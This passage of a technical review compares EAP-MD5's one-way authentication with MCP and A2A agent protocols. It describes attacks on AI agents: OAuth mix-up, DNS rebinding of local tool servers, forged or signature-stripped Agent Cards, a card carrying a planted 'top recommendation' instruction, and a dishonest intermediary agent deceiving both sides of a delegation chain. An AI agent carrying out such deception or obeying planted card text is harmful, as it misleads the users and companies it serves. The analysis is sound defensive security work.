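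The client gets no guarantee about the server, not even aliveness, because a rogue server can complete the exchange while the real one is switched off. The server gets a much stronger guarantee about the client, but with the restriction shown in its column, because the response does not include the server's name. If an employee uses one password for two networks, the employee's laptop may answer a challenge from the first network while trying to join the second.

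Wilson, Asplund and Johansson's *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* adds two grades that fit this case better. On Lowe's scale, agreement on data counts only if the parties also agree on each other's identities. In the added grades, *a* and *b* agree on the data, but *b* need not know who *a* is. An EAP-MD5 server gets the stronger grade, one-way injective agreement, even if the client uses the same secret on other networks.

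EAP-MD5 scores well in the server's column even though a live relay defeats it, because agreement covers only the data in question. In a live relay, the attacker passes the identifier and the challenge along unchanged, so the server and the laptop agree on both. They do not agree on a session key, because EAP-MD5 does not produce one.

One-way authentication can be sound, as it is in ordinary TLS. The client knows that the server took part in the same handshake that creates the session keys, so an attacker who forwards the handshake does not obtain the keys. Wilson and colleagues conclude that one-way authentication does not in general lead to a man-in-the-middle attack. A protocol that authenticates just one side must therefore have another flaw to be exploitable.

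### The four conditions

Asokan and colleagues give three "conditions for failure" of a tunnelled login. Puthenkulam and colleagues give four: the server cannot tell whether the login came from the far end of the tunnel, an attacker can pose as each side to the other at the same time, only the tunnel's keys protect the link, and the same credentials work inside and outside the tunnel. Both lists are specific to tunnels. The following four conditions generalise them to any exchange. They are derived from the tunnel attack and EAP-MD5, and no standard states them in this form.

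1. A party acts without proof of who is at the other end. An EAP-MD5 client joins the network without any evidence of the server's identity. The server has evidence that the client is active somewhere, but not that it is at the other end of this connection.
2. An outsider can get into the path, or a party can contact the outsider in place of the real endpoint. On a wireless network, this takes little more than a cheap radio that can act as both a client and an access point.
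3. Keys tied to the authentication do not protect the later traffic. EAP-MD5 produces no keys, so it always meets this condition. A tunnel around it supplies keys, but they belong to whoever opened the tunnel.
4. Others can relay what a party presents, or reuse it elsewhere. EAP-MD5 meets this condition because nothing in the response depends on the connection or the server, although the fresh challenge does prevent reuse at a later login.

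EAP-MD5 on a wireless network meets all four conditions. The live relay needs all of them, but other attacks need fewer. A rogue server that never contacts the real one needs only the first three, because it can ignore the client's response. An attacker who waits for a genuine login and then takes over the connection needs only the second and third.

A signed challenge from the server would give the laptop at least a guarantee of aliveness on Lowe's scale, but the first condition would remain because an attacker can relay the challenge. Only evidence tied to the connection itself would remove that condition.

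Designers can rarely do much about the second condition. Puthenkulam and colleagues judged it unrealistic to stop people from building false access points because the tools were so widely available. Cryptographic binding addresses the first and third conditions, as long as the login produces a key. With a method like EAP-MD5, which produces no key, an organisation can still address the fourth by ensuring that clients use the password only inside a tunnel whose certificate they have checked, so that the attacker has no response to relay.

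## What an agent and its tools prove to each other

In the booking example, the booking agent and the payment tool each need proof of the other's identity. MCP's rules for this depend on the kind of connection. MCP can run over HTTP, the protocol of the web, usually to reach a remote tool server. It can also run over "stdio", where the AI application starts the tool server as a program on its own machine and exchanges messages with it directly.

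### How the agent gets a token

Remote tool servers use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The person approves the access at a login server, which the standards call the "authorization server", and the login server then issues the program an access token. The login server may be part of the tool server or belong to another organisation.

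Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, sets out the sequence. For the payment tool it would go as follows:

1. The booking agent sends the payment tool a request without a token. The tool refuses it and usually gives the address of a small file.
2. The agent fetches the file, which names one or more login servers.
3. The agent picks a login server and fetches its description, which includes its official name, called the issuer.
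4. The agent obtains a client ID, which identifies the program to the login server.
5. The agent opens a browser at the login server, where someone with authority over the employer's account logs in and approves the access.
6. The login server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token.
7. The agent includes the token in every request to the payment tool.

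An agent that acts on its own behalf can get a token without the browser steps. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) already required tool servers to publish the file in step 2. The July revision removed MCP's opening handshake and sessions, so each request is now self-contained. Each request also includes the calling program's name and version, but these are self-reported, so the server relies on the token as evidence.

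PKCE protects the code in step 6. The agent generates a random secret *v* and sends a hash of it in step 5. It reveals *v* only when it exchanges the code, which shows that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the login. Someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it. The agent must refuse to continue if the login server does not advertise support for PKCE.

The client ID in step 4 is weaker evidence. Under the preferred method, the ID is a web address where the program's maker publishes a description of the program. This proves control of a domain. But if the program runs on a user's machine, the login server cannot verify which local program will receive the code. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that in that case an attacker's program could claim to be any client.

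### How the agent recognises the tool server

The payment tool uses its TLS certificate to prove that it controls pay.example, and MCP adds no second proof. A tool server also sends a name for itself, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), two servers may use the same name, and clients should not rely on it to tell them apart.

The rest of the login depends on the address in the agent's settings. Because the tool server names the login server, an impostor at pay-secure.example could name its own, and the agent would complete every step correctly with the wrong company. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the agent to check that the issuer in the login server's description is identical to the address it used to look up that description. The agent must therefore reject a description from attacker.example that gives honest.example as its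 issuer. This check stops one login server from posing as another, but it can't show that the tool server named an honest one.

### Tools without a login

Authorization is optional in MCP. A server that supports it over HTTP "should" follow the sequence above, and Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) likewise only recommends that servers authenticate all connections. A public weather tool may not need to authenticate its callers, but the protocol also allows a payment tool to skip authentication.

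A tool server that runs over stdio should take any credentials it needs from its environment (the settings it receives when it starts) rather than use the OAuth sequence. The application starts the server program itself and talks to it directly, so neither side needs a login to identify the other. But the program runs with the application's privileges and could read or delete the user's files, so an application that offers one-click installation of such programs must show the user the exact command and wait for approval.

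A malicious web page can sometimes reach a tool server that runs locally over HTTP, though developers have sometimes assumed that only local software could. The attacker uses DNS rebinding, which makes a domain name they control point to the user's own machine, so that a page in the user's browser can send requests to the local server. MCP requires servers to check which website a request came from. But INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that mcp-go, a software kit for MCP, lacked a related check in every release before 0.56.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* reports that the official Python kit did not turn on its protection by default. In both cases, a server without a login could carry out an attacker's requests.

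### Keeping a token in its place

A dishonest tool server could try the bearer tokens it receives on other services. MCP limits this with audience restriction, which means each token is marked with the one service that may accept it. The booking agent must send a "resource" parameter with the payment tool's address, both when it asks for approval and when it exchanges the code for a token. The login server marks the token for that address, and the payment tool must reject tokens meant for any other service. The agent must also send the payment tool only tokens from that tool's login server.

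Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that binding a token to its intended recipient works only if the login server supports the resource parameter, which agents must send either way. If the login server ignores the parameter and issues a general token, the payment tool has to refuse it unless the tool can confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it, but a careless tool server would accept it.

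Tool servers often rely on other services. Suppose the payment tool passes each charge on to a bank. It must get a separate token for this from the bank's login server. It must not forward the booking agent's token, a practice called token passthrough, because the bank might wrongly assume that the payment tool had checked it, and the bank's logs could show the wrong party as the source of a charge. If tokens were forwarded, a thief with a stolen one could also reach the bank through the payment tool. With separate tokens, the bank can at least tell that the payment tool is calling, though not on whose instructions.

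### The mix-up attack

Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and one application. An agent with many tools deals with many login servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the agent receives an authorization code from an honest login server and sends it to the attacker's server.

The agent might start a login at the attacker's server, which redirects the browser to the honest one. The user sees a familiar page and approves. The agent receives an authorization code and sends it to the attacker's server for exchange, because the login started there. The attacker can then redeem the code at the honest server. PKCE does not prevent this, since the agent sends the attacker its secret along with the code. The resource parameter doesn't help either if the attacker intercepts the request before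 it reaches the honest server.

The July revision requires the agent to record the issuer of its chosen login server before it opens the browser. The agent then compares the recorded issuer with the one named in the response, and if they differ, it must not send the code anywhere. But login servers only "should" include their name in the response. If the honest server leaves it out, the agent may continue with the login, and the check gives no protection. The Model Context Protocol specification says a later revision is expected to make the name compulsory.

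This resembles the downgrade attack on tunnelled logins, in which an attacker posed as an older client to avoid the binding check. Here, though, the attacker cannot switch the check off if the honest login server includes its name, because the agent must then compare that name even when the attacker's server claims not to support the feature.

### A token inside TLS and a login inside a tunnel

The MCP specification does not compare its tokens with tunnelled EAP logins. The comparison here is based on the two sets of specifications.

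In both arrangements, an encrypted channel authenticates only the server, and the caller then sends a credential through it. An ordinary access token is not bound to the TLS connection that carries it, just as an EAP-MD5 response is not bound to its tunnel. The payment tool checks that its caller holds a valid token and treats that caller as the booking agent, so it would also accept a thief who had copied the token from a log. MCP therefore combines two one-way checks without cryptographically binding them together, which falls short of the EAP standard's definition of mutual authentication.

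The two cases differ when the attacker tries to relay the credential. In the tunnel attack, the laptop answers the attacker's false access point, and the real server accepts the same answer. In MCP, the equivalent attacker would run another tool that the booking agent uses, perhaps one that shows seat maps. The agent sends this tool a token that names the seat-map service, so the payment tool rejects the token if the attacker forwards it. A server cannot make the same check on an EAP-MD5 response, because the response contains no server name.

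Audience restriction works much like the separate credentials that Asokan and colleagues considered for tunnels, but it takes little effort because a login server can automatically issue a different token for each tool.

In one respect a bearer token is weaker than an EAP-MD5 response. The response answers a single challenge, so an attacker has to relay it while the login is under way. A stolen token works until it expires, even if the booking agent is offline. Audience restriction can't stop this, because the thief uses the token at the service it was meant for. The specification requires secure storage and recommends short lifetimes, which limit the damage from a theft. (Sender-constrained tokens, which work only together with a private key, deal with the theft itself.)

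### What two studies found

MCP had no login requirements when it first appeared in November 2024. It adopted OAuth in March 2025 and made audience checks compulsory that June. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, examined how live servers had kept up. They used two search engines that index machines on the internet to find 28,715 candidate addresses, then sent each one an MCP handshake. This left 7,973 working servers:

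| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, a company's internal customer database, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

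They also tested OAuth logins in detail. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised open registration, which lets any program register itself as a client. After they removed duplicates and servers they could not test, 119 remained. They monitored the traffic between an AI coding assistant and each server, sent altered requests, and confirmed the results by hand.

All 119 servers had at least one flaw. In 114 cases, a stranger could register a program with any return address, so a user who followed the stranger's link and approved the login would send the code to the stranger. In 81 cases the login worked with PKCE missing or weakened, and in 72 the approval page did not show where the code would go. The study gives a total of 325 flaws, although its counts for the individual types add up to 335.

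Zhou and colleagues found a flaw in all 119 servers they tested, but they had chosen those servers because they offered open registration, which is where the most common flaw occurred. The result is therefore weak evidence about the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise open registration, or about servers on private networks. The study also predates the July revision, which deprecated open registration. Zhou and colleagues assumed that tool servers were honest and TLS was intact, so they tested whether an attacker could pose as a legitimate caller, but not whether one could pose as a tool server.

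Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, studied source code instead. They describe "caller identity confusion", in which a tool server logs in to another service once and then acts there for anyone who calls. For example, a tool server might log in to Slack with a company's token and post messages for whoever asks. Slack has correctly identified the tool server, which has not identified its caller. The booking example has the same gap between channels, one step earlier in the chain.

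Huang and colleagues collected 6,137 open-source servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software traced the path from each incoming tool call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for an authorization check along the way. When they couldn't tell from the code, they ran the server and made the call. They classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure because the servers never checked authorization, checked once and reused the result, or checked inconsistently. Popular projects were not reliably safer. Tested against manually checked projects, the authorization analysis had a false negative rate of 8 to 10% and a false positive rate of 4 to 5%.

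Huang and colleagues analyzed code and tested no live deployments. An attacker would also have to reach the server. A program that runs over stdio for a single user has little need to tell callers apart, but the analysis appears to count it like any other. In a separate check of 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, the team found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. That is a far smaller share than in the main analysis, but the problems are more serious.

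They blame the server developers for the confusion, not the MCP specification. This is partly fair, but a specification that makes authorization optional also makes such servers easy to build. Their suggested fix tied each caller to a session that began with MCP's opening handshake, but the July revision removed that handshake. A server that uses authorization now has to verify every request. If it stores something between requests, such as a shopping basket, it must not accept the basket's identifier as proof of who is calling.

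### The four conditions on this channel

The four conditions derived from EAP-MD5 apply differently to a remote tool server that follows MCP's login rules and to one that has no login:

| Condition | Server that follows the login rules | Server without a login |
|---|---|---|
| A party acts without proof of who is at the other end | Partly. The agent has proof of the server's domain name, but the server cannot tell the token's rightful holder from a thief | Yes, on the server's side |
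| An outsider can get into the path or take the place of the real endpoint | Partly. TLS protects the connection, but anyone who can reach the server can open another one, and the agent may have the wrong address | Partly, for the same reasons |
| Keys tied to the authentication do not protect the later traffic | Partly. The keys are tied to the server's certificate but not to the caller's token | Partly. The caller has not authenticated at all |
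| Others can relay or reuse what a party presents | Partly. A stolen token works at this server but not elsewhere | Does not apply, since the caller presents nothing |

Tool servers usually verify their callers less well than agents verify tool servers. EAP-MD5 has the opposite weakness, because the client has no way to authenticate the server. A stranger who wants to exploit the payment tool would therefore do better to call it than to impersonate it. The evidence for this is uneven, because both studies examined how servers check callers and neither measured how reliably agents check servers' certificates.

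For a tool server that runs over stdio, the second condition largely disappears because there is no network path for an outsider to enter.

### What a dishonest tool server can still do

If the agent has the right address and has checked the certificate, it can confirm that pay.example answered, but not that pay.example will charge the correct amount, keep the account details private or report truthfully whether the payment went through.

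A tool server also describes its own tools, and can label one as read-only or as able to destroy data. Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that an application might run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically but ask the user to confirm a destructive one. Since a dishonest server could label a destructive tool as read-only, clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A certificate can't show which servers deserve that trust, so the user or the employer has to decide. The server may also change its list of tools later.

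A malicious server can do harm even before it receives a token. During the login, the agent fetches several addresses that the server supplies, and these could point to machines inside the agent's network that an outsider cannot reach. In a cloud data centre, one such address may belong to a service that gives out the agent's cloud credentials. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that agents block private addresses and, outside testing, refuse unencrypted ones.

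The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the application show them what it is about to send. These safeguards help less when an agent works unattended.

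## What agents prove to each other

The planner and the booking agent belong to different companies, and either one could be an impostor. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (2026), now at version 1.0, treats agents as ordinary web applications. The agent that sends a task is the client, and the agent that receives it is the server. They establish identity through the connection rather than in each message. A message has a field showing whether it came from the client or the server, but no field for a signature. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, an early guide to the protocol, explains that this approach lets companies keep their existing security and identity systems.

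### One booking, step by step

Suppose the travel company runs its agent at booking.example. The planner first needs the agent's card, which it can fetch from a standard address on that domain, look up in a registry, or read from its own settings. If it fetches the card from the domain over HTTPS, the TLS certificate is evidence that whoever controls booking.example supplied the card. The travel company gets no evidence about the planner, which is harmless if the card is public. If the card comes from a registry, the certificate identifies only the registry, and the planner has to trust the registry to have the right card.

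The card lists the agent's addresses in order of preference, and the planner connects to the first one it can use, which may be on a different domain from the card. In the specification's sample card, the provider's website is on examplegeoservices.com and the agent's address is on example.com. These are placeholders, but real companies also host software on other companies' domains. TLS can't show that two domains belong together, so the planner has to rely on the card for that.

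The card also states which login methods the agent accepts. A2A supports API keys, passwords or tokens in an HTTP header, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login system built on OAuth) and mTLS. The planner has to obtain its credential outside A2A, which does not define how. The software company Red Hat (2025) notes that the card must not contain the credential. The planner then sends the credential with every request, which usually shows the booking agent only that the caller holds one of the employer's credentials. With mTLS, the caller also has to sign part of the handshake, so a thief would need the private key.

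The booking agent returns a task identifier and, when it has finished, a result. The result arrives over a connection that the planner opened, so the planner knows which domain it came from. To look up the task later, the planner must present its credential again, and the booking agent must check that the planner is allowed to see that task. A stranger who learns the identifier therefore can't read the ticket. But A2A results have no signature field either, so if the planner passes the ticket number to an expenses agent, the expenses agent can't verify where it came from. A result may also contain a link instead of a file, and the planner then depends on the server the link leads to.

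A booking can take hours, so the planner may ask for a notification. It gives the booking agent a web address and, optionally, a token to present there. When the ticket is ready, the booking agent connects to that address, this time as the client, with the planner as the server. The booking agent can check the planner's certificate, and the planner recognises the booking agent by the token. Anyone with a copy of the token could send a false notification, and if the planner did not set a token, the sender does not have to prove anything.

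The rules for notifications are inconsistent. One passage requires the planner to authenticate them with the agreed credentials, while another only recommends that it verify their source. Checking the task identifier is also required in one place and only recommended in another. The planner can avoid most of the risk by treating a notification only as a signal to look up the task over its own connection.

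The table shows what each side can learn, assuming that both check certificates:

| Step | Evidence for the planner | Evidence for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planner fetches the card | Who controls the domain that supplied it | None |
| Planner connects | Who controls the domain in the agent's address | None, unless the connection uses mTLS |
| Planner presents credentials | Nothing new | The caller holds a valid credential |
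| Planner receives the result | The result came from the domain in the agent's address | The caller's credential gives access to this task |
| Planner receives a notification | The sender holds the agreed token, if there is one | Who controls the domain in the notification address |

### Required, recommended and optional checks

Internet standards use capitalised words for the strength of a rule. MUST allows no exceptions, SHOULD allows them for a good reason, and MAY leaves the choice open. The A2A specification uses all three for its authentication rules:

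| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| Agents in production use encrypted connections | MUST |
| The server authenticates every request | MUST |
| The client checks the server's TLS certificate | SHOULD |
| The publisher signs the Agent Card | MAY |
| The client verifies at least one signature before trusting a card | SHOULD |

A2A requires the server to authenticate the client, but only recommends that the client check the server's certificate. A planner could therefore send its credential to a server it had never verified without breaking any requirement. On paper, A2A requires proof of identity only from the client, as EAP-MD5 does. (The A2A specification does not make this comparison, which rests on the wording of the two standards.) The specification that Google published in 2025 already required the server to authenticate the client.

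Unlike an EAP-MD5 server, a TLS server sends evidence of its identity. Ordinary HTTPS software checks this evidence by default and ends the connection if the check fails. Some developers deliberately turn the check off, for instance to get a test server working with a self-signed certificate, and may then forget to turn it back on.

If the planner does not check the certificate, it is open to an attack much like the live relay against EAP-MD5. An attacker who can redirect the planner's connection poses as the booking agent, receives the planner's credential and presents it to the real booking agent. Audience restriction would not prevent this, and the attacker could reuse the token until it expires, as with any stolen bearer token.

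### If the card states no login method

Both authentication fields on the card are optional. The server must authenticate every request according to the "declared authentication requirements", so if a card declares none, a request without credentials appears to comply. This is hard to reconcile with another part of the specification, which requires the server to limit access based on each caller's authenticated identity. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reads the specification as making authentication optional.

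Software can also reflect this reading. According to its documentation, KavachOS, a library for building A2A servers, lets developers allow unauthenticated calls by omitting the function that checks the caller. That is reasonable for an agent that reports the weather, but if the booking agent's developer omitted the function, anyone who found the agent's address could order flights.

Authentication in A2A can therefore be one-way in either direction. If a planner doesn't check certificates, only the client is authenticated, as in EAP-MD5, and if a booking agent requires no login, only the server is authenticated, as in ordinary TLS.

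### What a signature on a card adds

*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an early analysis of threats to A2A, includes forged Agent Cards. An attacker publishes a false card on a malicious domain to impersonate an agent, take over tasks or steal data. Altering a genuine card can be just as useful to an attacker. According to the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, someone who substitutes a card can send the client's calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise skills that the real agent lacks.

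TLS protects the card only while it travels over a connection. A signature stays with the card, so a client can still check it after the card has been in a registry or on a disk. The publisher signs a card as follows:

1. The publisher's software removes any existing signatures and most default values, then writes the card in a fixed form *C*, with its fields in a set order and no unnecessary spaces. Two programs with the same card will then produce the same bytes.
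2. The software writes a short header *h* with the signing algorithm and an identifier for the key. The header may also give a web address where clients can download the matching public key.
3. The software computes the signature *σ* = Sign(*k*, B(*h*) ‖ "." ‖ B(*C*)), where *k* is the private key and B is an encoding that turns bytes into plain characters.

The client rebuilds *C* from the card it received, gets the public key and checks *σ*. If anyone has changed a signed field, the check fails.

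How much a card's signature proves depends on where the client gets the key. The specification allows the client to fetch it from the address in the card's header or take it from its own store of trusted keys. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describes the first method. But an attacker who forges a card also writes its header, so they can give an address they control and sign with their own key. The signature will be valid, but it will show only that the card's author controls the key at that address. The client has to compare the address with something it already has, such as the travel company's domain, or use a key obtained separately. The specification recommends fetching keys over HTTPS, which stops an attacker from changing a key on its way to the client but does not show whose key it is.

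An attacker may also be able to avoid the check by deleting the signature. The specification recommends in one place that clients verify a signature before trusting any card, but in another that they verify signatures "when present". A client that follows only the second recommendation will accept an altered card that has no signature. This is a downgrade attack, like the one on tunnelled logins. A client can prevent it by remembering which agents sign their cards and rejecting unsigned cards from them.

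Old cards are a smaller problem. The card format has a version number but no expiry date, so an attacker could serve an outdated card with a genuine signature, perhaps one that lists an address the company no longer controls. Clients must not use expired or revoked keys, which limits this attack once the publisher has retired the old key.

### Domain, publisher and running agent

The planner does not know which program is answering, even if the certificate is valid and the card is signed with the right key. The certificate shows who controls the domain, and the signature shows that someone with the publisher's key approved the card, possibly a year ago. If an attacker has since broken into the server and replaced the booking agent with another program, both checks still succeed.

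Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares an Agent Card to a business card, because anyone can print one that says they are a doctor. It describes a way to tie a card to the program that serves it when agents run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. When an agent starts, the company's identity system gives it a certificate chain and a private key, and the agent's start-up code signs the card with that key. The management software then checks that the certificate belongs to the account allowed to serve the card. In "audit" mode it only records a mismatch, but in "strict" mode it marks the card as untrusted and can cut off the agent's network traffic.

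Red Hat was still developing this method and did not offer it as a supported product. It also points out that an attacker who compromises the company's build process could put an altered card into a genuine program, and the check would still pass. The identity belongs to a software account, so it doesn't establish which language model the agent uses or what instructions it has received.

None of these checks can show that a card is truthful. An attacker can register a domain, obtain a valid certificate for it and use their own key to sign a false card. To see what agents were publishing, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This is weak evidence about private agents, and the probe may also have missed public ones on subdomains. Two people independently labelled the cards, then discussed the ten on which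 they disagreed. They classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card described a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein and included an instruction that it "should be the top recommendation". A signature would have shown who wrote that instruction, but not whether the recommendation was reliable.

### Does OAuth make the authentication mutual?

*Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) states that A2A agents "establish mutual authentication via OAuth 2.0". The specification does not support this claim, because OAuth is only one of several login methods and an agent's card need not state any. When two agents do use OAuth, the token gives the booking agent evidence about the planner, but the planner has to get its evidence about the booking agent from the TLS certificate.

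An OAuth login over TLS can therefore authenticate both agents, but as in MCP, it does so with two separate one-way checks, which are not mutual authentication. A notification with its own token adds another one-way login on another connection but does not link the first two checks. A2A can provide mutual authentication in a single exchange if the agents use mTLS.

The paper's age doesn't explain the discrepancy, because Google's specification at the time also had the client send credentials and the server check them. The error does little to weaken the main proposals, which concern sensitive data. For example, Louck and colleagues want payment tokens to expire within 30 seconds to five minutes, which would limit the harm from a stolen token however the agents authenticate.

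### Flaws that remain when everyone follows the rules

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, September 2026) looks for flaws in the A2A specification itself. Its system uses language models to turn the specification into a state machine, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the transitions between them. One pass extracted definitions and another extracted rules. After merging the two and checking each entry against the text, the system had 929 statements, of which 283 described states or transitions. It built a separate state machine for each of six stages, from discovering an agent to finishing a task, then joined them and removed duplicates, leaving 37 states and 76 transitions.

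A language model then searched this map for missing checks. The system next tried to refute each candidate flaw, for instance by finding a rule that would prevent it. Five runs produced 17 candidates, and the system rejected one. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the other 16 by hand and confirmed 11. They rejected four because existing rules prevented them, and one was a duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 candidates were correct, a precision of 73.3%. A language model that received only the specification proposed nine flaws in two runs, and none survived the same checks.

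Precision does not measure how many flaws the system missed. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws found. At this precision, that F1 score requires 100% recall, so they seem to have counted only flaws that the system itself proposed. In a test on 14 other protocols with known state machines, the system recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, so its map of A2A may have similar gaps.

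The 11 confirmed flaws are listed below, with brief explanations in place of the paper's technical labels:

| Stage | Flaw | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | An agent can advertise skills it does not have |
| Discovery | Gap in the trust model for signing keys | The rules do not settle which card-signing keys a client should trust |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | A client can add a task to another client's conversation |
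| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | A client may go on receiving updates after losing access |
| Task execution | Integrity gap in partial results | Nothing adequately protects a result that arrives in pieces |
| Task execution | Concurrent access | A task may change between a check and the action that depends on it |
| Task execution | Unverified notification address | A client can have notifications sent to an address it has not shown it controls |
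| Interruption | Growing authorization | An agent can gain more access through requests made during a task |
| Interruption | Identity loss across several agents | Later agents cannot tell who started a task |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents can end up waiting for each other indefinitely |
| Interruption | No time limit | A paused task can stay paused forever |

Lotfi and colleagues assume that every party follows all the MUST and SHOULD rules and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing. This strengthens their findings, because they can't be blamed on careless developers. The study also excludes transport security and assumes that TLS works properly, which rules out the flaw most like EAP-MD5's, a client that does not check the server's certificate. It therefore provides no evidence on how often clients skip that check.

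The paper uses mathematical models, which a computer can check exhaustively within set limits, to confirm three of the flaws. Each model included A2A's existing protections, but the computer still found a sequence of steps that broke the security goal. With the proposed repair, the goal held. The paper does not demonstrate the attacks on running agents.

Context injection is one of the three. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier so that an agent can remember earlier requests. Tasks belong to the client that created them, but the specification doesn't assign contexts an owner. If a rival company has its own account with the booking agent and learns the planner's context identifier, it could add a task to that context and receive an answer based on the employer's travel plans. It could also plant false information that affects the planner's later bookings. The identifier is hard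 to guess if it is a long random value. The finding is open to some dispute because the specification requires authorization checks on every operation, and a careful developer might apply these to contexts too. Lotfi and colleagues read those requirements as covering only tasks, and want the specification to give each context an owner explicitly.

### How identity disappears along a chain

Identity loss across several agents bears most directly on authentication. Suppose the booking agent asks an airline's agent to issue the ticket, and the airline's agent needs access to the employee's frequent-flyer account. In A2A, the request for access can travel back along the chain:

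1. The employee logs in to the planner and asks for a flight.
2. The planner logs in to the booking agent with the employer's credential and sends the task.
3. The booking agent logs in to the airline's agent with its own credential and passes on part of the task.
4. The airline's agent marks its task as needing authorization.
5. The booking agent does the same with its own task, and the planner then asks the employee to approve.

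Each agent has correctly identified the one next to it. But the airline's agent can verify only that the booking agent called, not that the task came from the planner or the employee. The planner can verify only that the booking agent requested authorization, and the employee sees a request that appears to come from the planner. A2A has no standard field that carries the employee's identity to the airline or the airline's identity back to the employee.

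A dishonest booking agent can use this to deceive both sides. It can tell the planner that the airline needs access to the account when it wants that access itself, and it can tell the airline's agent that the employee has approved something they have never seen. It doesn't need to steal a credential or break into a connection, because both companies have authorized it to take part. mTLS on every connection would not expose either lie, because each certificate would correctly name the neighbouring agent.

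The closest parallel in EAP is the compromised print server described by Hartman and colleagues. That server claimed to be a different service, so a stronger binding could expose it. But the booking agent can identify itself truthfully and lie only about whom it is acting for.

The damage depends partly on how the credential reaches the airline. The A2A specification recommends sending it directly to the agent that needs it, over a secure channel outside the A2A messages. If the employee logs in on the airline's own website, the booking agent never handles the credential, though the employee may still approve a request without knowing its real purpose. If agents pass the credential back through the chain, each of them can copy it. The specification recommends that such credentials work only for the agent that asked for them, and that sensitive ones be encrypted for that agent. Lotfi and colleagues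 object that nobody can enforce this if the protocol never identifies the agent that asked.

Their proposed fix is a signed token that names the person or agent who started the task and each agent that passed it on. Authorization requests would have to include this token, so that the planner could show the employee that the airline's agent was asking through the booking agent. The resulting credential would be audience-restricted and sender-constrained, so an intermediary that copied it could not use it. They suggest building on OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard for swapping one token for another. Because one agent that ignores the token can break the chain, they argue that the protocol should require it rather than leave it to individual developers.

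The team reported the two flaws it considered most severe, identity loss and context injection, to the A2A maintainers at the Linux Foundation. The project's Technical Steering Committee responded, and the team says it is working with the committee to address both flaws in the specification.

Even an accurate record of the chain would not show what the employee had agreed to. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A does not define what a permission granted during a task covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY describes this omission as deliberate and says other systems should fill the gap. It has an interest in that conclusion because it develops an identity system for agents, but A2A does leave these terms undefined. An employee who approves access for one booking may not know whether the airline's agent can still use it next month.

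### Agents with no login between them

Some agents communicate without A2A. If the employer ran the planner and the booking agent inside one program, they could exchange messages by calling each other's functions. As with a tool server that runs over stdio, an outsider would have no network path in. But the sender's name in such a message is only text, so unless the program sets it automatically, any agent could write "planner" there.

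A message queue is a shared service where programs leave messages for others to collect. It may require a password from every program that connects, but the password proves only that the program is allowed to use the queue. If all the agents share one password, an agent that collects a message has no proof of which agent wrote it. Neither agent then authenticates the other, so this case differs from the one-way authentication of EAP-MD5.

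Companies may accept this because they trust everything on their internal network. Red Hat contrasts that approach with requiring every request to carry proof of its origin, and asks what would stop a malicious internal program from publishing a card that identifies it as the payment processor. An internal queue would lose its protection if the employer later let a travel company's agent connect to it, much as EAP-MD5 did when it moved from telephone lines to wireless networks.

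### The four conditions between agents

The table applies the four conditions derived from EAP-MD5 to three arrangements. The first two use A2A with a bearer token, and the third is a queue with a shared password:

| Condition | A2A, planner checks certificates | A2A, planner does not check certificates | Shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party acts without proof of who is at the other end | Partly. The planner has proof of a domain name, but the booking agent cannot tell the token's rightful holder from a thief | Yes, on both sides | Yes, on both sides |
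| An outsider can get into the path or take the place of the real endpoint | Partly. TLS protects the connection, but a false card can supply the wrong address | Yes, if the attacker can redirect the connection | Only with access to the queue |
| Keys tied to the authentication do not protect the later traffic | Partly. The keys are tied to the server's certificate but not to the caller's token | Yes. The planner may share its keys with an impostor | Yes. Nothing ties a message to an authenticated agent |
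| Others can relay or reuse what a party presents | Partly. A thief can reuse a stolen token, and whether it works elsewhere depends on who issued it | Yes. An impostor can pass the token to the real agent | Yes. Any agent can reuse the shared password |

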